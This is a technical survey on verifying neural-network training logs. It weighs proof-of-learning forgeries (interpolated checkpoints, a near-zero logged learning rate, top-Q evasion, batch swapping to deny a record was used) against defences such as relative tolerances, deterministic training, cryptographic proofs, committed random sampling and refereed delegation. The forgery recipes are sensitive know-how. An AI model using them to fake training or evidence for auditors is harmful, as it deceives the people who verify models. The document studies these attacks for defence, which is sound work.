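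The team tested both attacks at k = 100 and averaged the results over five runs. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted a forgery as successful if it took less time and storage than honest training and its reproduction errors stayed below those of the honest log under four distance measures. The condition on errors is strict because it means the forgery passes at any δ at which the honest log passes.

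| Data and network | Steps in the honest run | Forged lengths that worked, Attack II | Forged lengths that worked, Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Shorter forged logs generally left too much distance between checkpoints, and longer ones took more time to produce than honest training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot detect the forgeries by requiring a minimum number of steps. Only Attack III on the ImageNet classes supports this conclusion, where the forgeries had up to 18,000 steps and honest training had 20,200. On the two CIFAR sets, the longest successful forgeries had only 8% and 5% as many steps as honest training, so a verifier who knew how many steps such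 training normally takes could reject them.

Other obvious checks were less effective. The forgers perturbed early checkpoints more than late ones, so the models' accuracy rose over the log much as it does in real training. They also succeeded with images the honest trainer had never used, so comparing the two datasets would not have shown which was doctored.

### Who sets the checkpointing interval

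Fang and colleagues object that these attacks only work against a badly configured verifier. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, so the verifier accepts a checkpoint that is wrong by a tenth of the reference distance, which is the distance between two unrelated models. A smaller k allows a smaller δ. Doctored data cannot satisfy an arbitrarily small δ, because deep-learning libraries add small constants for numerical stability, and these leave some gradient even when the model's prediction is perfect. When Fang and colleagues reduced k and δ tenfold on CIFAR-100, Attack II no longer converged. They conclude that a verifier who sets k can stop the attack by choosing a small value.

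Fang and colleagues are right that the prover should not choose the checkpoint interval k. But the 2021 paper recommended one checkpoint per epoch, or 390 steps, so Zhang and colleagues were already stricter than the scheme they attacked. Fang and colleagues also plot Attack II staying well below a tolerance of 0.008 on both CIFAR sets. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that a tenfold reduction defeats the attack, unless k matters much more than the tolerance δ.

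### A learning rate close to zero

The dispute over k matters less than it seems, because Fang and colleagues found an attack that needs no doctored data and works at any k. Of the two factors that set the length of a training step, Zhang and colleagues shrink the gradient, which is hard. The forger can shrink the learning rate instead, simply by writing a smaller number in the log. The infinitesimal update attack has three steps:

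1. Place interpolated checkpoints between some initial weights and the stolen model, with neighbours much less than δ apart.
2. Log a learning rate so small that k steps cannot move the weights noticeably, whatever the gradient.
3. Fill in the rest of the log, including the data, with anything at all.

Suppose the initial weights are a distance of 71.5 from the stolen ones. Fang and colleagues measured this average distance between independently trained ResNet-20 models, and it stands in here for the distance between a random start and a finished model. An honest run of 78,000 steps with k = 100 has 780 intervals, so the forger divides the line between the initial and stolen weights into 780 parts of about 0.09 each. With a tolerance of 0.008 times the reference distance, δ is about 0.57.

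The verifier now recomputes an interval of 100 steps at the logged learning rate of one millionth. Zhang and colleagues' figure for unmodified CIFAR-10 batches suggests a gradient norm of about 8, so the weights move by less than 0.001. Because the verifier's copy barely moves and the logged checkpoint is 0.09 away, the error is about a sixth of what the verifier tolerates. Any log with somewhat more than 125 intervals would pass.

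Checking more often does not help, because adding intervals shortens the forged moves without limit, but honest errors do not shrink below a certain size. At k = 1, the log has 78,000 intervals and the forged moves shrink to about 0.0009. In the 2021 experiments, honest errors for a single step reached 0.001 of the reference distance, which is about 0.07 here. Any fixed tolerance that accepts every honest step is therefore nearly 80 times the size of the forged moves.

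The infinitesimal update attack takes little computation, since interpolation needs only about one operation per weight for each logged update, which is at most the work of one forward pass. Fang and colleagues put Attack II at (43n + 1)k forward passes or more per logged update, where n is the number of optimisation rounds. Each round takes the equivalent of three forward passes to compute the gradient and about 40 to differentiate that gradient with respect to the images, an estimate based on the running time of Zhang and colleagues' code. The 1 in the formula is for interpolation. With n = 10 and k = 100, Attack II takes at least 43,100 forward passes per logged update, compared with 300 for honest training and 1 for the infinitesimal update attack. In the example, forging the whole log with the infinitesimal update attack takes 780 forward passes, while the honest run takes the equivalent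 of 234,000.

The figure of 431 forward passes per forged step for Attack II is probably too high. At that rate, the attack would save work only up to about 540 steps, which is fewer than it needs on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues measured a saving up to 4,000 steps. The optimisation may often end before its tenth round. Either way, the infinitesimal update attack needs far less work.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack against a verifier who recomputed every update, and the errors stayed far below the tolerance on both CIFAR datasets. Checking whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line would not stop the attack, since any path made of short enough moves works equally well. The log records the tiny learning rate, so a verifier with rules about acceptable settings could object to it.

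### Tolerances that vary

When a verifier recomputes steps from an honest training log, the errors are usually larger early in training than later, when the model has nearly converged. The errors in a forged log stay level throughout. Zhang and colleagues therefore considered a tolerance that tightens as training proceeds, but noted that a forger can respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

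A verifier could set a separate tolerance for each step. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about the noise, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest updates, say 99%. They also proved that, for a given distribution of forged updates, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the second value is below the first, no tolerance meets both goals. The proofs only show that these values exist. Calculating them requires the distribution of the noise at that step, which depends on the prover's hardware and software, and nobody has a good enough model of it.

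A more practical repair ties the tolerance to the size of the update. Fang and colleagues suggest accepting a step only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

and they tested α = 1. Some geometry shows what this requires. The two updates must lie within 60 degrees of each other, and neither can be twice as long as the other. In the worked example, g is about 0.09 long and g′ less than 0.001, so the tolerance drops below 0.001 and the check fails.

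The forger could raise the learning rate until the lengths match, but g′ would also have to point roughly towards the stolen weights. Ordinary data don't seem to provide such a gradient. Fang and colleagues computed the update from each training example separately, both from fresh weights and after 200 epochs of training, and no update brought the model closer to the victim's weights. An update within 60 degrees of the right direction would have done so, unless it overshot.

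The relative tolerance rejected both Attack II and the infinitesimal update attack. Honest training can also take very small steps, so it was also tested on an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, which it accepted in all five runs. A smaller α would be stricter. For example, α = 0.1 limits the angle to about 6 degrees, but it also requires honest noise to stay below a tenth of the update.

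Fang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether a forger can get past even an optimal one. The tests covered attacks designed for a fixed tolerance. A forger who knew the new rule would look for data whose gradients fall just inside the 60-degree cone, which is harder than making gradients vanish but may be possible. For a verifier that recomputes steps today, the relative rule is still clearly better than a fixed δ.

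### Training that repeats bit for bit

If the verifier could reproduce the trainer's weights exactly, δ could be zero, but software settings that force deterministic arithmetic don't ensure this when the two parties use different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA processor and got different weights on each. Different processors split long sums differently, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

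One remedy is to compute with more digits than the model needs and round the result after each operation. This usually removes the small differences between machines, but it fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, a trainer whose machine gets 2.5001 rounds to 3, while an auditor whose machine gets 2.4999 rounds to 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "up" and the auditor copies that decision. Copying every decision would cause new mismatches, however. If the two machines get 2.0001 and 1.9999, both round to 2 on their own, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore records decisions only for values far enough from a whole number, which also keeps the record shorter.

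With this method, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across the three processor types. They trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Because the results match exactly, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes instead of weights. Each builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to every checkpoint. If the top values differ, the parties descend the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 17 comparisons for 78,000 checkpoints. A judge then recomputes only the interval leading to that checkpoint. Proof-of-learning would need to store the weights at every step to achieve a low error rate, which they estimate takes more than 140 times as much space as their method.

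This defeats interpolated checkpoints because the auditor's weights stay the same while the logged weights change, so the hashes differ. But the auditor has to repeat the whole training run to build the second tree. The auditor should copy a rounding decision only where its own value is close to the rounding boundary, because otherwise the trainer can again make small changes to the weights.

At larger scale, trainers have to weigh exactness against speed. Much of the recent work concerns attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. Computing the gradient of attention requires adding contributions from many parts of the processor, and fixing the order of addition makes some parts wait for others. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%.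 Better scheduling made that pass up to 1.28 times faster on NVIDIA H800 processors. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a throughput loss of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. These are maximum figures for one operation, so the slowdown of a whole training run should be smaller.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, so a repeatable run also needs repeatable text generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews work on this problem. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed in September 2025 that generated text varies mainly because the number of requests the server processes together varies, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Developers of SGLang, software for running language models, reduced the overhead of fixing this to about 34% and worked with another project to extend the approach to fully reproducible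 reinforcement-learning training.

Deterministic training therefore seems to have acceptable overhead for a trainer who wants to be auditable, if the auditor can use the same type of processor. This work does not demonstrate exact repetition across processor types at the scale of current language models.

### Why an exact stage proof rejects interpolated checkpoints

A stage proof requires every new set of weights to equal the result of the training program, so the forger has no tolerance to exploit. In the one-weight model with a scale of 100, suppose the stolen weight is 2.00 and the starting weight is 1.57. The forger interpolates in 43 moves of 0.01 and sets the learning rate to zero. A verifier that recomputes each step with a tolerance of 0.02 accepts every move, but the circuit rejects the first. Going from 157 to 158 requires u = −1, and with η = 0 the row η·g = 100u + r₃ then forces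 r₃ = 100, which is outside the range from 0 to 99. A stage in which the weight stays at 157 would satisfy the equations but bring the forger no closer to 200.

Zhang and colleagues recommended this remedy in 2021 but expected its overhead to be overwhelming. They argued that a forger would have to do almost as much computation as the trainer, because the work of proving a computation grows slightly faster than the computation's size. This argument assumes the forger must prove as many steps as the trainer, so the statement being proved has to fix the number of steps.

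### Proofs for approximate arithmetic

Some recent proof systems accept approximate results, so the trainer doesn't have to match one fixed-point program exactly. This reintroduces an error tolerance, so a chain designer has to ask what it covers and whether a prover could exploit it.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sumcheck protocol so that the prover and verifier can use approximate arithmetic. The protocol proves that a sum is close to a claimed value, and the verifier accepts small discrepancies in every round. A false polynomial therefore only has to come close to the true one at the random point, rather than match it. This lets a cheating prover start with a large error and shrink it round by round. Bitan and colleagues prove that the error is unlikely to shrink to the accepted level if it starts out large enough.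 The starting size required depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the degree of the polynomial and the number of rounds.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, by Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), extends this to whole circuits of additions and multiplications, using the layer-by-layer method of the GKR protocol. Let C(x) be the exact mathematical output of the circuit, with no rounding anywhere, and let y be the output that the prover claims. The protocol has two thresholds, Δ₀ < Δ:

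- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

The protocol gives no guarantee for errors between Δ₀ and Δ. A designer should therefore assume that a cheating trainer can introduce an error of up to Δ, and expect an honest trainer to stay within Δ₀. The bound limits the error relative to the exact result, whereas a fixed-point proof guarantees the result of a rounded program without bounding how far rounding has moved it from the exact one.

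If one circuit contains all the steps of a stage, errors do not add up across the steps, and Δ limits the error in the final output regardless of how many steps there are. Das and colleagues achieve this by choosing the error thresholds backwards from the circuit's input. If the output error exceeds Δ, then with high probability the error also exceeds the threshold at every later check. However, the error in a false claim can shrink greatly in each round. For a polynomial of degree 2, their bound allows up to about a 20% chance that the error falls to a hundredth of its largest possible value. The last check must therefore detect extremely small errors, and Δ₀ has to be far smaller than Δ.

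The number of digits required grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit, and each training step adds depth. For a circuit with 100 layers and a billion gates, and a verifier that may wrongly accept with probability one half, the formulas of Das and colleagues allow for up to 9,000 sumcheck rounds. Each round uses about 36 bits of precision, for a total of more than 300,000 bits, compared with 24 bits in an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. Their analysis needs this much precision to guarantee soundness, but a sharper analysis might need much less.

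Ordinary training would not meet the honest threshold over a long stage. The full rerun of ResNet-20 in the 2021 experiments ended at a distance of about 68 from the original, so at least one of the two runs must have ended about 34 or more from the exact result. A threshold that accepted both would be nearly half the distance between unrelated models, which is too loose to be a useful check. With approximate proofs, the trainer does not have to follow a particular rounding program, but still cannot prove an existing floating-point run of that length.

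Splitting the stage into many short proofs would keep each honest error small, but it would again allow interpolated checkpoints. Each proof would start from the prover's approximate output from the previous one, so the prover could move up to Δ towards the stolen weights each time. Two honest repetitions of a single ResNet-20 step differed by up to 0.07, so Δ₀ would have to be at least 0.035 to accept both. About 2,000 single-step proofs with that tolerance would cover the whole distance of 71.5. The same drift can occur wherever one approximately proved stage starts from the output of another.

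How the designer measures the error also matters. The protocol of Das and colleagues bounds a single output, while a model has many weights. If a designer applied a bound of 0.001 to each of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights separately, the weights could be off by a combined distance of 0.52, nearly the tolerance that the infinitesimal update attack exploited. It would be safer to bound the distance over all the weights together and to set Δ well below the distance the stage is supposed to cover. For short proofs, the statement could also include the relative rule of Fang and colleagues.

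Approximate proofs are also weaker under the Fiat-Shamir transform, which a chain would usually need. The transform lets a prover try different messages until the hash gives a favourable challenge, and a prover who can shrink an error gradually can benefit from this in many rounds. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to the limit their analysis allows. In a 20-round protocol over the complex numbers, an overall soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to only about 2⁻¹⁰ in a single round, so a prover would need roughly a thousand attempts to get a favourable challenge in that round. Das and colleagues offer a version that avoids Fiat-Shamir and needs only one message from each party, but it relies on the verifier's secret random choices, so the prover's answer convinces only that verifier.

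## Choosing which steps to recompute

A tighter tolerance helps only with the steps the verifier recomputes. Recomputing every step takes as much computation as training did, so the verifier picks a sample. A forger who can predict the sample needs to compute only those steps honestly.

### Checking the largest updates

The 2021 scheme recomputes the Q largest updates of each epoch, which exposes the false jump in a log spliced from two real runs. But the forger can also rank the updates by size before submitting the log. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues warn that a forger who knows Q can make Q real updates per epoch with a very large learning rate, so that the verifier checks only those updates.

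Fang and colleagues turned the warning into a working forgery, the blindfold top-Q attack:

1. Place one checkpoint at the start of each epoch, evenly spaced on the line from some initial weights to the stolen model.
2. From each of these, run kQ real training steps with a large learning rate and log the Q checkpoints that result.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with interpolated checkpoints that lead to the start of the next one, keeping every interpolated move shorter than the Q real updates.

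The forgery was tested with Q = 5 on both CIFAR datasets. The verifier always selected the five real updates in each epoch, and would have reached a false one only with a larger Q. Unlike the infinitesimal update attack, this forgery does not need a loose tolerance. Even a verifier that could reproduce training bit for bit would accept the log, because every update it recomputes is real.

The real updates don't have to be very large. Suppose the initial weights lie 71.5 from the stolen ones, as in the earlier example, so each of the 200 epochs has to cover about 0.36. With k = 10, an epoch has 39 updates, of which 5 are real and 34 interpolated. If each real update has length m, the five together move the model at most 5m off its path, so the interpolated updates have to cover at most 5m + 0.36 in total. Each can be shorter than m as long as m is above about 0.012. A single step with a gradient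 of length 8 and a learning rate of 0.01 has length 0.08. Jia and colleagues suggest testing the model's accuracy periodically as one remedy, because huge updates would reduce it, but updates this small may not reduce it noticeably.

Fang and colleagues estimate the forger's work at 3kQ/s + 1 forward passes per logged step, where s is the number of steps per epoch and the 1 is for interpolation, as in their other estimates. With k = 1, Q = 5 and s = 390, this gives 1.04 forward passes, compared with 3 for honest training. The derivation splits an epoch into Q real and s − Q interpolated updates, so for larger k the formula is right only if s counts logged updates instead of steps. At k = 10, an epoch has 39 logged updates, and the forger needs about 4.8 forward passes for each, compared with 30 for honest training.

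The forger trains kQ steps per epoch, the same number that the verifier recomputes. At k = 10 and Q = 5, each does about 13% of the steps of a full run. Raising Q, another suggested remedy, increases the forger's work and the verifier's work at the same rate.

### Subsets that could stand for the whole log

The verifier wants to check a *representative subset* of the updates in the log. Fang and colleagues call a set of updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the log does. Checking such a set is therefore as good as checking every update. The complete log is trivially representative, but anyone designing an efficient scheme hopes that a much smaller representative set exists and takes little work to find.

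Nobody knows how to find a successful rule for choosing which updates to recompute. According to Fang and colleagues, it would have to identify the updates that training needed to reach its final weights, or those that could not exist if an earlier update had been wrong. Researchers who study optimizers have worked on similar questions without settling them. The rule would also have to account for how updates relate to one another, whereas ranking updates by size uses only the length of each one.

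It is hard to pick a small representative subset of steps reliably. A forger can train honestly up to some checkpoint, swap the weights for any others, and train honestly from there. A training step depends only on the state it starts from, so every update after the swap is valid and the log contains exactly one false update. Any representative subset must include that update, which the forger can put anywhere. A rule that reliably picked small representative subsets would therefore have to locate the false update before anyone had recomputed it.

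### What random checks find

A verifier who cannot find a representative subset can still check intervals at random and accept some chance of missing a forgery. If a share f of the intervals is false, c random checks miss all of them with probability of about (1 − f)ᶜ. The 78,000-step run has 780 intervals at k = 100. The table gives the chance that the checks hit at least one false interval, assuming the verifier recognises a false interval when recomputing it.

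| False intervals out of 780 | 10 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| 8 (about 1%) | 10% | 26% | 67% |
| 78 (10%) | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 390 (50%) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking ten intervals repeats only 1.3% of the training and almost always exposes a log in which half the intervals are false. If only one interval is false, finding it with 95% probability takes 741 checks, which is nearly the whole run.

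Faking a single interval saves the forger no work if the other 779 are real, but submitting a shorter log does. Suppose the forger trains a new model for 99 intervals and then jumps to the stolen weights in the 100th. That takes 13% of the work of the honest run, and ten random checks miss the jump nine times out of ten. A verifier who knows how long such training normally takes might object to the length. A verifier who ranks the intervals by how much the weights change would find the jump immediately.

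The forger can escape the ranking by dividing the jump into many small moves. Random checks will then constantly land on false intervals, but recomputation exposes them only if the error exceeds the tolerance δ. The table below compares the three forgeries. In the first row, the random checks are drawn from a full-length log of 780 intervals.

| Forged log | Q largest updates, fixed δ | Ten random checks, fixed δ | Ten random checks, exact comparison |
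|---|---|---|---|
| One jump between real runs | Found | Found with probability 1.3% | Found with probability 1.3% |
| Q real updates per epoch, the rest interpolated | Missed | Found only if the errors exceed δ | Found almost certainly |
| Moves shorter than δ throughout, learning rate near zero | Missed | Missed | Found |

A verifier should therefore recompute the steps with the largest updates along with some chosen at random, and should compare results exactly or with a tolerance that shrinks with the update. Even then, the verifier will catch a forger only with some probability.

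### Drawing the sample after the commitment

The probabilities above hold only if the forger cannot predict the draw. A forger who knows which ten intervals the verifier will pick can train only those ten and invent the other 770. A forger who can still edit the log after the draw has the same advantage. The prover must therefore commit to the complete log before the verifier draws the intervals, and the draw must use a source of randomness that the prover can neither predict nor influence. The sampling rule can be public, since knowing that the draw is uniform does not help a forger.

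Proposals for verifying large training runs follow this order. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the prover first hands over only hashes of the training transcript, and verification comes later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests recomputing the training between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It also warns that a prover might submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. Every interval would then reproduce perfectly, so the verifier must also examine the code.

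*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking training runs in scientific collaborations, implements this approach. At the end of each epoch, the trainer builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's checkpoints and posts its top hash to a public ledger. SciCheck then selects segments to check using randomness that appears only after the trainer posts the top hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, which cuts checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. By the formula above, which SciCheck also uses, 29 checks have about a 95% chance of catching a run with a tenth of its segments fabricated.

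Revealing the draws epoch by epoch saves storage, but it creates a weakness if the total number of checks is fixed. A trainer who counts the checks knows when none are left and can fabricate the remaining epochs without risk. The formula holds if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run, but the trainer must then keep every checkpoint until the end.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to replace recomputation with statistics. Their verifier trains a reference model and compares the submitted run's gradients and losses with those of the reference run. This caught some tampering, but none of the detectors they tried rated fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest runs. Only recomputation exposed these fabricated runs. On networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, each spot-check took under 1.5 seconds, but the complete procedure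 took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run.

A prover who wants a log that anyone can check later, without a live verifier, could use a hash of the commitment to draw the intervals to recompute, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform. Ten checks are then far too few. If half of the intervals are false, about one draw in 1,000 misses them all. A forger can keep changing an irrelevant byte of the log and rehashing it until such a draw comes up, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. With 100 checks, it would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

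### Letting a rival find the false step

The verifier can rely on someone else who has repeated the entire run, like the auditor in the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, instead of guessing where a false step might be. A referee then has to recompute only the first step on which the two parties disagree to expose at least one of them as wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this idea, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks.

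In Verde, a client gives two trainers the same training program and fixes the initial weights, data and settings. Each trainer returns a hash of the final state. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. Otherwise a referee, which may be the client, narrows down the dispute in two phases.

The first phase finds the step where the two trainers' runs first differ. Each trainer sends the hashes of N checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. Both trainers then rerun the segment that ends at that checkpoint, saving N finer checkpoints, and the referee compares again. With N = 20, four rounds are enough to find one step among 78,000. Each trainer repeats a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + … of the run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. However, more checkpoints take more storage, which rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few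 terabytes for a language model with 8 billion weights.

The second phase finds the operation. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. For each one, the trainers record what it is, which operations feed into it, and hashes of the numbers going in and coming out. They send the referee a hash of each record. The referee first confirms that these hashes combine into the checkpoint hash from the first phase, so that neither trainer can change its story, and then finds the first record on which the trainers differ. There are three possibilities:

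- **The operation or its connections differ.** The referee compares both records with the model that the client specified.
- **The inputs differ.** If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a proof that its hash belongs to that checkpoint, and only the honest trainer can supply one. If it comes from an earlier operation, the trainers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee looks it up.
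- **The outputs differ.** The referee takes the agreed inputs, runs this one operation and sees who is right.

Only the last case requires the referee to do any of the model's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that settling one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed to rerun the step. The procedure still finds a single false step among 78,000 every time, because an honest trainer has computed all the steps.

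That guarantee depends on at least one trainer being honest. If all of them cheat and report different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last, which is also false. If they all report the same false result, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues note that trainers might collude, or fail together because they rent the same data centre, and that someone has to pay for the duplicate run. The trainers also need bit-for-bit reproducible arithmetic, since otherwise two honest trainers would dispute each other's results. The team's library for this slowed training of a billion-weight language model by 67% on an A100 processor, so two trainers together would do about 3.3 times the work of an ordinary run. The team estimates that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times the work of the computation it covers.

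Other schemes use optimistic verification, described in *Game of Coding* (2026), in which a result stands without a duplicate run unless a challenger disputes it. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to repeat the run. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within a set time fails the audit, and a judge can penalise either the trainer for false training or the auditor for a false alarm. The scheme needs only one honest auditor among several, but someone has to start the audit. *TAO* (2025) makes a result final if nobody challenges it within a certain period. It allows a separate error margin for each operation so that the parties can use different hardware, but a designer must then reassess what a cheating prover could do without exceeding those margins.

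If a client has one run in ten, chosen at random, repeated in full, this takes 10% of the training work on average and catches 10% of forgeries, whatever their form. Using the same 10% for 78 random checks in every run also catches 10% of full-length logs with one false interval, but it catches nearly every log with a tenth of its intervals false. Full repetition is therefore worth the computation mainly where a single false step matters or where a credible threat of an audit deters cheating.

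Challenges work better for outsourced training than for checking the histories of old models. The challenger needs the weights, the data and the exact program, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that the owner of a closed model will share its weights only with auditors it trusts. For a model trained years ago on private data, there may be nobody who can challenge the claim.

### Proofs that cover every step

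The verifier of a stage proof doesn't have to choose which steps to check, because the proof's statement includes every step, and one false step makes the whole statement false. The verifier still tests only a few random points, but in the sumcheck protocol a single random point almost certainly exposes a false claim, whereas a random check of a training log will probably miss one false interval out of 780.

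The sampling problem returns if the verifier checks only some of the proofs. zkLoRA has a separate proof for each step, so a verifier might save time by checking only ten steps out of 1,000. If one of the 1,000 proofs were invalid, the verifier would have a 1% chance of catching it. A recursive proof avoids this problem because there is only one proof to check.

The same applies to whole stages. If a chain has twelve stage proofs and an auditor checks three at random, the auditor will miss a single invalid proof three times out of four. A forger needs only one unchecked or unproved stage, because they can insert the stolen model there and then train and prove every later stage honestly. The proofs of Abbaszadeh and colleagues take 0.13 seconds each to verify, so checking all twelve at that speed would take less than two seconds.

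## Checking the training data and settings

If the verifier recomputes every step and every result matches the log, the logged data could have produced the logged weights. This does not prove that the logged data was used, because a different batch can produce nearly the same update.

### Different batches, nearly the same update

A training step averages the gradient over a batch, and averages of large samples from the same source resemble each other. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turn this into a bound. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. The update from a random batch of b examples lies a distance of ε or more from the average update with probability at most

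σ² / (bε²).

If b is large enough, two batches that share no examples will both land close to the average, and so close to each other.

Data forging exploits this by keeping every checkpoint in the log and swapping some of the batches for others that give nearly the same updates. The forger is the trainer, who has the complete log and wants to hide what went into the model. The trainer only has to replace the batches in steps that used the unwanted record, whereas a thief with only the final weights has to invent a whole training history.

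Thudi and colleagues repair a step by drawing random batches from the remaining data, computing the update for each, and keeping the batch whose update brings the model closest to the logged checkpoint. They tested this on LeNet5, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits with a learning rate of 0.01. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the forger drew replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. Using larger batches reduced the error far more than drawing from a larger pool of images.

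Forging takes less computation than retraining. A record normally appears once per epoch, so removing it from a run of 20 epochs requires repairing 20 steps. Trying 200 candidates for each step takes 4,000 gradient computations. Retraining on MNIST for 20 epochs with batches of 100 would take 12,000.

The paper is about machine unlearning, or removing a record's influence from a trained model, for instance when a person withdraws consent under European privacy law. The reliable method is to retrain without the record. A trainer who wanted to avoid retraining could leave the model unchanged and submit a forged log as evidence of having done it.

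### Denying that a record was used

A model's owner could also use a forged log to dispute the result of membership inference, a family of statistical tests that predict whether a given record was in a model's training data, typically from how well the model fits it. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) show how to produce a log in which the record never appears and which ends at almost the same model. They call this a proof of repudiation. It shows only that training without the record could have led to nearly the same weights, which they consider enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

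Preparing a separate forged log for every record would take too much computation, so Kong and colleagues reuse work across records. At each step they split the dataset into a few parts and find one replacement batch to use for all the records in each part. They also let one forged log omit a whole group of records. With 50,000 records, 200 candidate batches, five parts and groups of ten, their formulas give 6,000 gradient computations per training step instead of 10 million.

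They tested a LeNet5 on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10, all trained for 20 epochs with batches of 100. They rebuilt models from the forged batches, then ran five membership-inference attacks on the original and rebuilt models. They report valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the MNIST records and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 records. For a repudiation to be valid, the rebuilt model must be close to the original, and the attacks must give the same results on both.

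The method fails for records that resemble nothing else in the data. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with a batch size of one, where the gradient from a record is a multiple of the record. If the disputed record is not a linear combination of the others, no replacement can reproduce its gradient, unless the model already predicts the record perfectly. A trainer would therefore find it easier to deny having used an ordinary photograph of a cat than a distinctive painting or an unusual medical file, and the distinctive records seem more likely to be disputed.

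### How far forged updates exceed ordinary noise

A forged step passes only if the verifier mistakes its error for hardware noise. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given checkpoint. A verifier can test these conditions efficiently on an actual run, and they held at every checkpoint the team sampled. In a talk on the work, Baluta suggested using the test to settle lawsuits by artists who say companies trained models on their work.

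This result assumes a verifier who accepts no error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that this is realistic only when the verifier has the original seeds, software and hardware. They therefore measured the ordinary noise from recomputing training steps and how far the errors in forged updates exceed it. They trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights on tables, images and text, recomputed each step ten times and recorded the largest error. Then they ran the published forging attacks on the same logs.

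| Arithmetic used in training | Largest ordinary error | Forged error, whole batch replaced | Forged error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times larger | from 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times larger | varies with the example and the stage of training |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times larger | similar, or up to 10 times larger |

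A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary noise will therefore catch a forger who replaces whole batches. Replacing a single example is harder to detect, since the rest of the batch stays the same and dilutes the difference. The replacement is easiest to hide when the model already fits the original example well, because that example contributes little to the gradient and many others could take its place.

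The two groups' measurements do not quite agree. For LeNet with batches of 1,000, Suliman and colleagues found ordinary errors of 10⁻⁸ on one processor and 10⁻⁷ between two types of processor. Thudi and colleagues report a forged error of 10⁻⁶, only 10 to 100 times larger. Both groups' measurements still show larger errors for forgeries than for ordinary training.

The bottom row of the table matters most, because developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 and a trainer has the best chance of hiding a single record there. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In one example, a verifier with an RTX 4090 processor measures errors of 10⁻⁸ and sets the tolerance accordingly. An honest trainer who used a Tesla V100 could show errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail. Loosening the tolerance to accept that trainer makes forgery easier.

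Forging with no error at all is possible in principle. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network, two different examples never give the same gradient, but two different batches can. Let d be the number of input values per example and d₁ the number of units in the first hidden layer. A sufficient condition is

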